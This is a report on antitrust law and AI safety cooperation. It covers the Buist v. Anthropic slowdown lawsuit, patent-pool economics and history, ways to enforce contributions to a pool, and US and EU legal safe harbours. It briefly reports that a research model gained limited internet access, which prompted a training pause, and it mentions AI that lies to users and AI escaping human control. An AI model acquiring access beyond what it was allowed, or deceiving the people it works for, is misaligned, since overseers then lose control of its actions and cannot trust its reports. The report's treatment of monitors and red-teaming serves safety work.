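On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California. As Huamani reports, they say the agreement to slow down took shape mainly on 12 September, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed Dario Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs also point to a statement, signed in July, in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

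The subscribers claim that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, because someone who pays $20 a month expects the model to keep improving. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also says that AI could escape human control if self-interested companies settle its safety rules in private agreements. He assumes, as the Supreme Court did in *Professional Engineers*, that competition will give people safer products.

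The companies had not commented when the first reports appeared, but their first defence is likely to be that they never agreed to anything. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that point to an agreement, not just to similar decisions made independently. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, which is not a promise to delay any particular model.

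However, a public invitation can be part of a conspiracy. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them as recipients and asked them to make cheaper cinemas raise their prices and stop showing two films for one ticket. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that accepting such an invitation was enough for a conspiracy, even without a prior agreement among the distributors. Each had known that the plan needed the others. The subscribers could argue that the developers knew the same about a slowdown, but they would have to show that the developers accepted a definite plan and acted on it.

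A pause that began soon afterwards may not help the plaintiffs much. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and the plaintiffs could present this as part of the slowdown. But OpenAI has said it stopped because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and a company that finds a fault in its own system has a good reason to stop whatever its rivals do.

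The developers could also say that they were asking the government to act, and antitrust law generally protects such requests. The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint" among the companies themselves, not to the companies asking for government action or an exemption. If the developers also made a private agreement, asking for legislation would not protect it.

Even if the subscribers proved there was an agreement, they would also have to show that it harmed them. They would need to compare the models they received with those they would otherwise have had, which is difficult when developers also delay releases because of technical problems or too little computing power. In early December 2026, a case filed in mid-September would normally still be at its first stage, when the defendants ask the judge to dismiss it. If the judge dismisses the case because the public statements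 were not an agreement, developers will still not know whether they could lawfully sign one.

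## Free-riding and enforcement inside a pool

A lawful agreement to share safety techniques can still fail if its members contribute too little. A company that gets its rivals' work for free has less reason to do its own, and it may keep its best work out of the pool.

### A technique that neither developer builds

Suppose a safety technique costs $10 million to develop and is worth $7 million to each of two AI developers. Its combined value of $14 million exceeds its cost, so it is worth building. But if the pool's rules say that members must share everything for free, a developer that builds it alone loses $3 million while its rival gains $7 million. Each waits for the other, and neither builds it. If they agree in advance to pay $5 million each, each gains $2 million.

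A larger pool lowers each member's share of the cost but makes staying out more tempting. Five developers could each pay $2 million for a net gain of $5 million. If one refuses, the other four would still gain $4.5 million each by going ahead. A developer that expects the others to go ahead and share the result would rather pay nothing and gain the full $7 million.

In these figures, a technique is worth the same to a developer whether or not its rival has it. But a good safeguard can also win customers. Suppose exclusive use would bring one developer an additional $6 million, all from customers who leave the rival. It would then gain $3 million by building the technique alone and keeping it secret, but only $2 million by splitting the cost. With these costs, a developer refuses to share on equal terms whenever exclusive use would bring it more than an additional $5 million.

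The rival can sometimes persuade the developer to share the technique by paying more of the cost. If the developer keeps the technique secret, the rival loses $6 million. If the developer shares it and the rival pays $7 million of the cost, the rival breaks even and the developer gains $4 million, so both are better off than under secrecy. This works because the customers only move from one company to the other.

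No payment between two companies can make sharing a technique worthwhile for both if sharing would reduce their combined profit. Suppose a developer could charge hospitals a premium worth $15 million for the only model with the safeguard, and competition would remove that premium as soon as a second model had it. The developer would gain $12 million by keeping the technique secret, but the two companies would gain only $4 million between them if it were shared.

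Royalty-free pools tend to attract techniques that give their owners little advantage. Charging for know-how is also awkward, because buyers can't judge what it is worth without seeing it, and may not need to pay once they have seen it.

### When joint research produces more

A standard economic model for predicting whether competitors will do more research together or separately comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). In the model, two companies first decide how much research to do and then compete to sell the same product. If one company does an amount *x* of research, its own cost of making each unit falls by *x*, and its rival's falls by β*x*. The spillover β runs from 0, when the rival learns nothing, to 1, when the rival benefits as much as the company that did the research.

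The price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the two companies' total output, and each unit costs *c* to make before any research. The research itself costs γ*x*²/2, so doing twice as much costs four times as much. If the companies choose their research separately, each does

*x* = (*a* − *c*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose it jointly to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does

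*x* = (*a* − *c*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²].

The second amount is larger when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which means when β is above one half.

The threshold is one half because that is where two effects of research on a rival cancel out. Research lowers the rival's costs, but it also makes the company that did the research a tougher competitor. In the model, the two effects together change the rival's output by (2β − 1)*x*/3*b*. Below one half, research hurts the rival, so companies that decide jointly do less of it. Above one half, research helps the rival, a benefit that companies take into account only when they decide jointly.

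The following table gives the results if *a* is 120, *c* is 60, *b* is 1 and γ is 2:

| Spillover β | Research by each company, separately | Research by each company, jointly | Total output, separate research | Total output, joint research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.8 | 9.5 | 52.6 | 47.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| 0.8 | 10.5 | 18.8 | 52.6 | 62.5 |
| 1.0 | 8.6 | 24.0 | 51.4 | 72.0 |

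Customers also gain from joint research when spillovers are large, because the companies produce more and the price falls. They no longer gain if the companies also stop competing for customers. At a spillover of 0.8, the companies would then do even more research (22.7 each) but cut their total output to 50.4, less than if they had never cooperated. Competition law makes a similar distinction when it tolerates joint research but not joint pricing. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected their ranking for small spillovers, where separate research produces more than either kind of cooperation.

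They also pointed out that an agreement can change the spillover, raising it to as much as 1 if the companies merge their laboratories and communicate perfectly. Suppose two developers keep most of their work secret, so that β is 0.2 and each does 15.8 units of research. If a pool obliges them to share every result but lets each set its own budget, β rises to 1 and each cuts its research to 8.6 units. If they also set their research budgets together, each does 24 units. A duty to share therefore works much better when combined with a duty to pay for research.

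The economic model treats research as a way to cut costs, whereas many safeguards make an AI system more expensive to run. The model can still cover safeguards that customers value, because a $1 rise in what customers will pay has the same effect in the equations as a $1 fall in costs. But it leaves out harm to people who are not customers, so even joint research would probably fall short of what the public needs.

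Nobody has a good estimate of the spillover rate β for AI safety techniques. It is probably well above one half for general methods that developers publish in full, such as the 2017 method of training AI systems on people's judgments. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin likewise expected generic research to spill over more than work on a specific product. Spillover is probably much smaller for the filter on a company's main product, because the company withholds the training examples and settings. A rival that needs a year to work these out benefits less than one that has them immediately.

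The amount of published safety research doesn't show that spillovers are large everywhere, because developers choose what to publish and have most reason to publish what they lose least by sharing. The model provides good support for jointly funding general methods, such as ways to detect deception in an AI system. It provides weaker support for jointly developing the safeguards that companies advertise to customers, unless the companies also agree to share the details.

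### Invention after a pool forms

Historical evidence on patent pools is mixed, and the older pools look worse. The first American pool, the Sewing Machine Combination of 1856, included nine patents that a manufacturer needed to build a modern machine. It lowered the licence fees for those patents, as Cournot's theory of complements predicts. But Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser found that patenting fell while the pool lasted, and that sewing speed, measured in stitches per minute, improved more slowly.

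Lampe and Moser (2013), in *Patent pools and innovation in substitute technologies*, compared patents and new companies in the pool's technology with those in a substitute, a different kind of machine. They found that innovation in the substitute increased substantially, although it was technically inferior. The pool charged outsiders more than members and could sue them, so outsiders had good reason to work on technology it did not own. An AI safety pool could similarly drive start-ups towards weaker safeguards that its patents did not cover.

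One industry might be unusual, so the same economists studied 20 pools that formed between 1930 and 1938 in industries from hydraulic pumps to furniture covers. During the Depression, the US government temporarily exempted most industries from antitrust law and tolerated pools that it would otherwise have challenged. *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2013) uses 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948 to compare 433 narrow categories of technology that contained pool patents with 828 related categories in the same industries that did not. Both groups had followed similar trends before the pools formed.

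Each additional pool patent in a category reduced applications there by about 0.36 a year, or 14% of the average. The decline was about 9% in the first five years and 17% after that. Some of the missing patents may have been trivial ones that companies would have filed only as protection against lawsuits. But when Lampe and Moser gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited, the decline was still 11%.

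Free-riding among members cannot explain most of the fall in patenting. Sixteen of the pools had grant-back clauses, which may have encouraged members to rely on each other's research. But companies outside the pools filed about 97% of the patents, and leaving out the members' patents hardly changed the estimate. Almost all of the fall occurred in technologies where the pool had combined the patents of competing companies. An outsider that improved such a technology risked a lawsuit from the whole group, and some members had also agreed to divide the market between them.

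Colour film shows how this could delay a better product. In the early 1930s Kodak and Technicolor were separately trying to develop a single-strip process to replace an expensive one that used three strips of film. They pooled their patents in 1934, and the work slowed. Kodak introduced its single-strip film soon after court decrees ended the pool in 1948 and 1950. Colour films rose from 20% of American releases in 1950 to 58% in 1954.

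Modern pools face stricter conditions, but some still have the problem. Joshi and Nerkar (2011), in *When do strategic alliances inhibit innovation by firms?*, compared owners and licensees in optical disc pools, which cover products such as DVDs, with companies that did not take part. After the pools formed, the participants produced fewer and lower-quality patents than the others.

Vakili (2016), in *Collaborative Promotion of Technology Standards and the Impact on Innovation, Industry Structure*, studied seven major pools formed between 1997 and 2004 and reached a more favourable conclusion. Using matched comparisons, he estimated that the pools increased later inventions based on the pooled standards by about 14%. These pools could include only essential patents and had to license everyone on the same terms, so outsiders had less to fear from them than from the pools of the 1930s.

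The two results may be partly compatible, because Joshi and Nerkar looked at the participants while Vakili counted later inventions by anyone. Vakili found that specialist technology companies and start-ups accounted for the increase, and that companies which made both the technology and the final product invented less. The leading AI developers are in the second group, since they build their own safeguards and sell the models that use them. Flamm also cautions against generalising. In *A Tale of Two Standards*, he compared two optical disc pools with different organisation and licensing policies and found that they had very different effects on innovation.

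### Medicines and green technology

The Medicines Patent Pool is a better precedent for a pool with a public purpose. The United Nations backed its creation in 2010 to make HIV drugs cheaper in poorer countries, and it later expanded to drugs for hepatitis C and tuberculosis. It persuades drug companies to license their patents, then offers sublicences to manufacturers of generic drugs. More than 60% of its licences are royalty-free.

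Galasso and Schankerman (2020), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, followed 173 products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. Once a drug entered the Medicines Patent Pool for a country, the chance that at least one generic manufacturer had a licence there rose more than five-fold. Because the pool might have chosen drugs that manufacturers already wanted, they also compared its drugs with others it had tried and failed to get a licence for, and found similar results.

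Far fewer of the licences led to sales. In the countries with sales data, which excluded sub-Saharan Africa, a licence became more than seven times as likely, but the chance that a licensee launched the drug rose by only 40%. The pool licenses many countries as a package, and a manufacturer may want to sell in only a few of them. An AI safety pool could similarly report many licences while few developers used the safeguards.

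Lucy Xiaolu Wang, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied whether this pool discouraged research. According to UMass Amherst, she found that adding an HIV drug to the pool raised the share of generics in a country by about seven percentage points and was followed by a weak increase in clinical trials and drug approvals. Wang writes in The Conversation that companies outside the pool ran more trials of drug combinations that included the pool's compounds, while the drug companies in the pool shifted their attention to new compounds.

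However, the drug companies gave up little by joining, because they licensed their patents mainly for countries where they earned little and kept the rich markets to themselves. An AI developer that shared a safeguard would usually be helping companies that compete for the same customers. The closest it could come to the drug companies' arrangement would be to license the safeguard only for products it does not plan to sell, such as a small model for rural clinics.

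The Eco-Patent Commons had few results, even though anyone could use its patents for free. IBM, Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony launched it in January 2008 to share patents on environmentally friendly technology. Thirteen companies eventually pledged 248 patents on 94 inventions. In *Innovation and diffusion of clean/green technology*, Hall and Helmers (2013) compared 238 of these patents with others in the same technologies. They thought the pledged patents might help the technology spread, but it was too early to tell.

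With more data, Contreras, Hall and Helmers (2018), in *Green Technology Diffusion*, found no sign that it had. They compared how often later patents cited the pledged ones before and after the pledge, using similar patents outside the commons as a control. The pledged patents had attracted fewer citations from the start, and the pledge did not change this. They also questioned inventors whose patents cited a pledged one. Only ten answered, all from companies in the commons, and none knew that the pledged patent was free to use.

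The commons had no membership fee and let each company choose which patents to pledge. Xerox pledged one that expired less than 18 months later. By July 2017 about four-fifths of the patents were no longer in force, many because their owners had stopped paying renewal fees. Users did not have to register, so members could not tell whether anyone used the technology, which made it hard to justify further effort to their managers. The organisers closed the commons in 2016.

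Members also told the researchers that the commons had offered patents without the help needed to use them. Some had hoped to benefit poor countries, but the companies had never patented the inventions there, so people there had always been free to use them. Those people lacked training and practical advice, which a patent licence like SAIL's does not provide either.

### Making members contribute

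A pool can discover fairly easily that a member has withheld a patent, because patent offices publish patents and applications. A member that withholds know-how leaves no public trace. The usual tools for enforcing contributions therefore differ a lot in what they can detect:

| Tool | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Membership fee | Unpaid bills | Whether the member does any safety research |
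| Reciprocal licence | Published patents in the agreed field | Inventions that the member keeps secret |
| Grant-back | Patented improvements | Unpatented improvements |
| Suspension of members that sue | Lawsuits | Members that contribute nothing but sue nobody |
| Audit | A gap between what a member shares and what it uses | Techniques that the auditor does not know about |
| Expulsion | Nothing by itself | Anything that the other tools miss |

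Fees solve the free-rider problem only if the pool spends the money on research. SAIL's annual fee of $25,000 can pay for administration, but developing the $10 million technique would take 400 such fees. A pool could charge large developers much more and use the money to pay whichever member or outside laboratory did the work. This would also reward members that contribute more than they receive.

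**Reciprocal licences** should cover every patent a member holds in the field, so that members cannot contribute only their least valuable ones, as they could in the Eco-Patent Commons. They should also cover patents held by a member's subsidiaries. Otherwise a developer could move its best patents to a subsidiary and stay in the pool with almost nothing to license. An administrator can check ownership in public registers, although a new application may take up to 18 months to appear.

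**Grant-backs** keep improvements to a shared technique open to every member, but they can also discourage members from making improvements. Suppose a company could make a filter faster for $3 million. The faster filter would be worth $5 million to the company if no rival had it, but only $2 million if every rival did. Under a free grant-back the company would not do the work, even though the improvement would be worth $10 million to five members together. The same concern about free licences to future inventions arose in the 1969 case against the carmakers. A grant-back that let the company charge a reasonable royalty would preserve more of the incentive.

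Suspending the license of a company that sues is easy to enforce because lawsuits are usually public. The Eco-Patent Commons let a patent owner withdraw its free permission from a member that sued it over any environmental patent, or from an outsider that sued it over any patent. This protects members from patent suits but doesn't make anyone contribute. It also has little effect on a company that doesn't use the pool's technology, since that company loses nothing by being suspended. The clause should cover only patent suits in the pool's field, so that a member can still sue a rival for stealing its secrets without losing its license.

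Of these tools, only **audits** can find withheld know-how. Suppose a developer gives the pool a filter and says it is the one that protects its own chatbot. An independent auditor could run 10,000 secret test prompts through both. If the shared filter missed 400 dangerous requests and the chatbot's own filter missed 100, the developer would have to explain the difference. It might have held back its best training examples, or the chatbot might have other safeguards that the auditor could not switch off. To find out, the auditor would need to see the code and interview the engineers, without telling other members what it learned about the developer's future products.

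Expulsion deters only members that expect to gain from staying. Suppose two developers build one technique together every year, and each gains $2 million a year after paying its $5 million share of the cost. If one secretly contributes nothing and the other has to pay the full cost, the cheat gains $7 million that year, $5 million more than by cooperating. Expulsion then costs the cheat $2 million a year, so it ends up worse off only if the cooperation would have lasted at least three more years. If the cheating goes unnoticed for two years, the cooperation would have to last at least six more. Few AI developers can be confident that a technique, or even a rival, will still matter in six years.

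An expelled member keeps what its engineers have learned, even if the pool cancels its patent licences. Members could limit what they lose this way by exchanging know-how in stages. If two developers shared their training examples in ten equal batches, each could stop after receiving a poor one and would lose only a tenth of its material. The developers could also have their engineers work in one laboratory, where each company would see the work as it happened. A company could still hold back its best engineers, but the other would probably notice.

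### Whom a pool may shut out

Membership rules can reduce free-riding, but competitors can also use them to exclude a rival. The Supreme Court considered such rules in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press was a news agency owned by its members, who published more than 1,200 newspapers. Members could not sell the agency's news to outsiders. An applicant that did not compete with a member could join fairly easily, but one that did had to win a vote of the members and pay a large sum unless its competitor waived these conditions. In New York the payment would have been more than $1 million.

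The Court held that these rules violated the Sherman Act. It thought that lack of access to the largest news agency put the excluded newspapers at a serious disadvantage, even though other agencies existed and the newspapers could still publish. The agency could still choose its members, as long as it did not count competition with an existing member against an applicant. An AI pool that let each member veto its own competitors would risk the same ruling.

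The Court gave groups more freedom to enforce their rules in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery & Printing* (1985). About 100 office supply shops owned a wholesaler together and shared its profits. They expelled one member, Pacific, without a hearing. The wholesaler said Pacific had failed to report a change in its ownership, while Pacific believed the other members objected to its wholesale business. Pacific could still buy at members' prices but no longer received a share of the profits.

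The Court refused to treat the expulsion as illegal per se. It recognised that a purchasing group needs rules to work well, and held that the lack of a hearing did not in itself make the expulsion an antitrust violation. The per se rule might apply if the group had market power or controlled something competitors needed to compete effectively. Otherwise a court should use the rule of reason.

A small safety pool with several alternatives would therefore face little legal risk if it expelled a member that refused to contribute. The risk would grow if the pool became so successful that insurers or cloud companies required its safeguards, because an expelled developer might then lose access to its customers. In that case, the pool should state its reasons in writing, let the developer reply, and offer it a paid licence to the patents, even if the developer could no longer receive confidential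 know-how. A pool that wanted the European safe harbour would have to license its technology to all potential licensees on FRAND terms anyway.

Small developers usually have few patents to contribute and little money for fees. A rule that every member must bring 100 patents would exclude most of them without improving safety. A pool could instead base fees on revenue or accept contributions such as testing, and explain why any other condition is necessary. For example, it could reasonably require members to have secure computers before it shared confidential training examples with them, but it would struggle to justify the same requirement for using a published patent.

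Open-weight developers present a harder problem because attackers could download their models and study any confidential filter built into them. This is a good reason to withhold some know-how from these developers, but not to refuse them a patent licence or a warning about a common fault. A pool could admit them but share sensitive material only if they promised not to release it. If it excluded them entirely, they could point out that its members sell closed models and would gain customers from the exclusion.

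Chinese developers could make a similar complaint if a pool excluded them only because of their nationality. Export controls would justify withholding material that American companies may not legally send them, but would not normally justify refusing a licence to a published patent. A pool that shared the SAIL manager's worry about respect for intellectual property could refuse any company, Chinese or American, that had recently copied a member's models through distillation, and let the applicant challenge the evidence before an independent panel.

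Excluding Chinese developers could also disadvantage the members. Scherer cites Stanford figures that attribute 74% of the AI patents filed from 2010 to 2024 to China, although the number of patents is a poor measure of their quality. He also reports that Yehua Zhang, a technology lawyer who practises in China, has urged the Chinese government to set up its own pool. If it did, developers in each country could share patents at home but still face lawsuits abroad from the other pool's members. A safeguard might then spread quickly among American companies without reaching a Chinese model that people worldwide can download.

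## Legal protection under existing law

Developers that have agreed on what to share can reduce their legal risk before they start. In the United States, they can ask the government about the plan, or register a joint project to limit the damages they might have to pay. In Europe, they mostly have to judge the plan for themselves. None of these options prevents a private lawsuit.

| Protection | Who applies, and with what | How long it takes | What they gain | What stays exposed |
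|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | The companies involved, with a full written description of the plan | Often months | A statement of whether the department intends to sue | Private and state lawsuits, and a later change of mind |
| FTC advisory opinion | The companies involved, with a similar description | Often months | The FTC's view, and sometimes a chance to stop before it acts | The same lawsuits, and action by the Justice Department |
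| US registration of a joint venture | Any member, with a short letter and a draft public notice | Up to 30 days | Actual instead of treble damages | Government lawsuits, and anything outside the registered project |
| US registration of a standards body | The body, with documents on its work | Up to 30 days | The same limit on the body's damages | The companies that write the standard |
| EU research exemption | Nobody needs to apply | No wait | An automatically valid agreement | Agreements above the market-share limit or with banned terms |
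| EU guidance letter | Companies with a new legal question | No fixed deadline | The Commission's view, and usually protection from its fines | Decisions by courts and national authorities |

### Asking an American agency first

A business review letter, like those that cleared the patent pools, deals with conduct that companies have not yet started. According to Felstead, the Justice Department may say that it has no present intention to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to say. A favourable answer applies only to the companies that joined in the request, and the department can change its mind. But the department reports that, as of 2008, it had never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. That record should reassure executives worried about prison, but their companies could still have to pay damages.

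Apparently, no leading AI developer had asked for a letter by late 2025. Felstead suggests they may fear getting no clear answer, which would leave them less certain than before and worried about an investigation. The department may also keep the documents if the companies withdraw their request. If it answers, it publishes the request too, so a plaintiff's lawyer can read how the companies described their plan.

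In September 2026 a senior American official said that enforcers needed to know more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. An article in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, suggests business review letters for coalitions that use restricted AI models for defence, such as Project Glasswing. The letters would partly be a way to supervise such coalitions, which could become fronts for cartels.

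The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. The commissioners answer new or important questions, and their staff may answer others, but a staff opinion does not bind the commissioners. If the commissioners withdraw their own opinion, they will not act against a company for having relied on it, as long as the company disclosed all the facts and promptly stops the conduct. This protection is firmer than the Justice Department's, but it binds only the FTC.

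During the COVID-19 pandemic, both agencies showed that they could work much faster. In a joint statement in March 2020, they promised to answer questions about public health and safety within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The law firm Pillsbury cites the statement as an example of official support for cooperation that benefits the public. In April the Justice Department cleared a plan by medical suppliers to work with the government on getting masks and gowns to hospitals. In July it cleared Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and four other drug companies to share information about their factories to produce antibody treatments sooner. The companies had promised not to exchange information about prices.

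The Department of Justice's *Business Reviews* lists fast procedures for hurricanes and the pandemic, and the department could probably create another for AI without new legislation. However, the pandemic was an emergency that nobody disputed, and the seven days began only when the agency had all the information it needed. Developers might take weeks to explain an unfamiliar AI project well enough for the seven days to begin.

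### Registering a joint research project

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers protection that does not depend on an official's opinion of the plan. Congress passed the original act in 1984 for joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. Its supporters argued that the threat of antitrust suits was holding back American technology, and AI developers make a similar argument today.

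Suppose Google and Anthropic signed a contract to develop a monitor that detects when a coding agent is lying to its user. This project should qualify because the Act covers running experiments, testing engineering techniques, building prototypes and exchanging research information. The two companies could also agree on how to patent and license what they invented together. Felstead thinks the Act would also cover joint work on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and on shared measures of how well a model resists attack.

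The Act is much less useful for a patent pool. It generally excludes agreements that require members to license inventions made outside the joint project. Google and Anthropic could therefore use it for the new monitor but not for a cross-licence of their existing safety patents, which is the kind of exchange SAIL arranges. The Act also excludes agreements to divide markets, exchanges of price or cost information that the project does not need, and most restrictions on how members sell their products. Felstead concludes that an agreement to pause development would probably fall outside it.

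A project that qualifies automatically gets the rule of reason, even if the members file nothing, and this also applies to claims under similar state laws. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to most safety research anyway, so the main benefit is certainty. The limit on damages is more valuable, but the members have to register to get it. The Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* sets out what they must do:

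1. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, they send the Justice Department and the FTC a letter that names the project and its members and describes its nature and objectives.
2. They attach a draft notice for the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and name someone who can approve the final wording.
3. The department publishes a notice that identifies the members and describes their work in general terms.
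4. If the membership or the aims of the project change, the members file again within 90 days.

The members can keep the details confidential. Google and Anthropic might tell the public only that they were researching "methods for monitoring AI systems". But the limit on damages applies only to work their notification covers, so a vague description in the notification itself could cost them a lot of money. If ten million subscribers each lost $20 because of a registered project, the members would owe $200 million instead of $600 million, plus interest and legal fees. If a claim was frivolous, the members could recover their own legal fees.

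Registration does not mean the government approves of the project. The Department of Justice instructs its staff to check each notification for signs of an antitrust problem, and they may open a preliminary inquiry. They must still prepare the public notice, which the department has to publish within 30 days of receiving the notification. Registering is therefore quicker than waiting for a business review letter, and members can start work before they file.

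If the members went beyond research and ran the finished monitor together as a commercial service, they could limit their damages for that service only if its main facilities were in the United States. Any foreign company involved would also have to come from a country whose antitrust law treats American companies in such ventures as favorably as its own.

### Standards bodies and the companies left outside

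In 2004 Congress extended the Act to standards bodies that work by consensus and meet conditions much like those of the American National Standards Institute. Such a body must file a notification within 90 days of starting work on a standard. The National Fire Protection Association, whose 1980 vote the steel companies packed, filed its first on 20 September 2004. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* shows that the association later sent an updated list of its standards work and technical committees. The Frontier Model Forum would find it harder to qualify, because it has only six members and does not let outsiders take part on equal terms.

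The extension protects the standards body but not the companies that participate in it. If the steel companies' scheme happened today, the association would owe only actual damages for standards work it had registered. The company that organised the vote would still owe three times the plastic manufacturer's $3.8 million loss, or $11.4 million. The distinction seems sensible because participants usually have more to gain from a dishonest standard than the body does. But an AI developer whose engineers helped write an honest safety standard would also face treble damages if a court later found that the standard unlawfully excluded a rival.

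Felstead asks whether the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme might count as a standards body. Even if it did, the developers would gain little, since the Act would limit the damages owed by the auditor but not those owed by the developers.

### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

Until December 2024, companies could check a planned collaboration themselves against the agencies' 2000 guidelines. If competitors combined their work in a way that made them more efficient, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to any restriction reasonably necessary to the project, even if it was a type they might otherwise treat as illegal per se.

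The guidelines also described two main safety zones. One covered companies that together had no more than 20% of the market. The other covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Felstead doubts that either would have helped the leading AI developers. The research zone might have covered a project between two of them, such as the monitor for coding agents, if OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were each doing comparable work. It would not have covered a project that all five developers joined, although that project would spread the monitor most widely.

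Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* reports that the agencies withdrew the guidelines because they thought the guidelines had been overtaken by court decisions since 2000 and used outdated methods of analysis. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. When the agencies opened their inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, he said in the FTC announcement that his predecessors had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment". Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that collaborations that help competition were "not only permissible but also encouraged".

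Several organisations used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI, including the research organisation RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, according to Just Security. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The investment firm a16z (2026) wanted safe harbours to cover AI evaluations and information about misuse, but thought sharing plans for prices, output or innovation should remain "highly suspect". Under a16z's approach, a developer could safely tell its rivals about a new jailbreak, but probably could not safely give them early warning of what its next model will be able to do.

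Other commenters asked for general rules that would also cover some AI work. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, proposed restoring the 20% limit and adding a 25% limit for research. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asked the agencies to bring back the old health care rules on exchanging data and to give more protection to data that are anonymous, combined or old. The added protection would suit annual accident statistics but not a warning about an attack in progress.

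The market-share limits would exclude the companies whose cooperation matters most for the most capable models. A safe harbour that covered particular kinds of information, whatever the companies' market share, would work better. a16z also proposes market-share tests and notes that start-ups would easily pass them. It invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in a rule that they can use and the largest companies cannot.

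The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that the most serious risk is deterring useful projects, because products that companies never develop may be lost for good. But a sharing agreement can also prevent useful work. If two developers share one filter, nobody can know whether they would have built a better one by competing.

The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines by early December 2026. Developers would welcome them but could not rely on them to plan very far ahead. The 2000 guidelines remained in place through four changes of president before the agencies withdrew them without a replacement, and a future administration could do the same to new ones.

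### Self-assessment in Europe

Until 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the European Commission and ask for an exemption. They now have to decide for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions of Article 101(3), and keep evidence in case an authority challenges it. The Commission's block exemptions and guidelines make this easier for some agreements.

The European Commission's 2023 regulation on research and development exempts joint research by competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they sign the agreement. All members must have full access to the results. The regulation does not exempt an agreement that fixes prices or stops members from doing their own research in the same field after the project ends. If the members' combined share later rises above 25%, they keep the exemption for two more years. The International Center for Law & Economics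 (ICLE) wants the American agencies to copy this two-year rule.

Two start-ups with 5% of the market each could therefore develop a monitor together without much legal work. Google and OpenAI would probably exceed the limit and have to rely on the guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which the Commission also revised in 2023. The Commission regards most research cooperation as harmless, especially at an early stage, but is more concerned when each company could have done the work alone. According to the regulation, as quoted by Felstead, joint research is most likely to bring progress when the companies contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". Developers could make this case more convincingly for detecting deception, which nobody can yet do reliably, than for a filter that each of them already knows how to build.

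The 2023 guidelines also set out the conditions for technical and sustainability standards, and companies must check their own plans against those too. If a question is new and important enough, they can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter under a notice it revised in 2022. One good question would be whether an AI safety standard counts as a sustainability standard. A letter does not bind courts or national authorities, but the Commission does not normally fine companies that relied on one in good faith.

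The Commission has issued few such letters. In April 2020 it cleared a plan by makers of generic drugs to cooperate on preventing shortages in hospitals. In July 2025 it accepted, with conditions, a plan by a group of car companies to negotiate jointly for licences to standard-essential patents. AI developers could cite that letter to support joint negotiations with the owner of a patented safeguard, but not to support an agreement among themselves on how to use the safeguard.

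### Promises for a more powerful AI

Hua and Belfield divide their fourteen forms of AI cooperation into two groups. Twelve are ways for developers to build trust now, such as exchanging information, monitoring each other and setting standards. The other two are promises that developers would make today but carry out only if AI became far more powerful. Under a windfall clause, a developer would give away a large part of any extraordinary profits. Under an assist clause, it would stop competing with a rival that was close to building such an AI and help the rival instead.

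Hua and Belfield suggest either keeping each form of agreement outside Article 101(1) or preparing a case for it under Article 101(3). The trust-building measures fit this approach fairly well, because developers can limit what they exchange and remain free to compete. A windfall clause also leaves them free to compete. An assist clause is much harder to defend, since its purpose is to end competition between two companies. Hua and Belfield warn that an agreement that complies with Article 101 could still break other competition rules, such as those on mergers. They wrote before the 2023 guidelines, so a developer would have to check their advice on information exchange and standards against the current rules.

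Felstead examined the assist clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter under American law and thinks that a promise to stop competing might be lawful by itself, because a company may withdraw from a race alone. But OpenAI also promised to help the rival and to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements". The rival would presumably have to accept, and a court could then treat the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output. The charter gives no firm test for when the clause applies, and says only that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A lawyer could say little about the legality of such a vague promise until the companies had negotiated an agreement.

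### Are the procedures too slow?

The article in Just Security argues that these protections do not suit AI research, because engineers need to talk within days, while agency letters often take months and the research act requires a contract. Felstead partly agrees. The act's definition of a joint venture may include informal cooperation, but its rule-of-reason provision covers only people "making or performing a contract". Felstead's shorter article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), calls a business review request the "more onerous" alternative to new guidelines.

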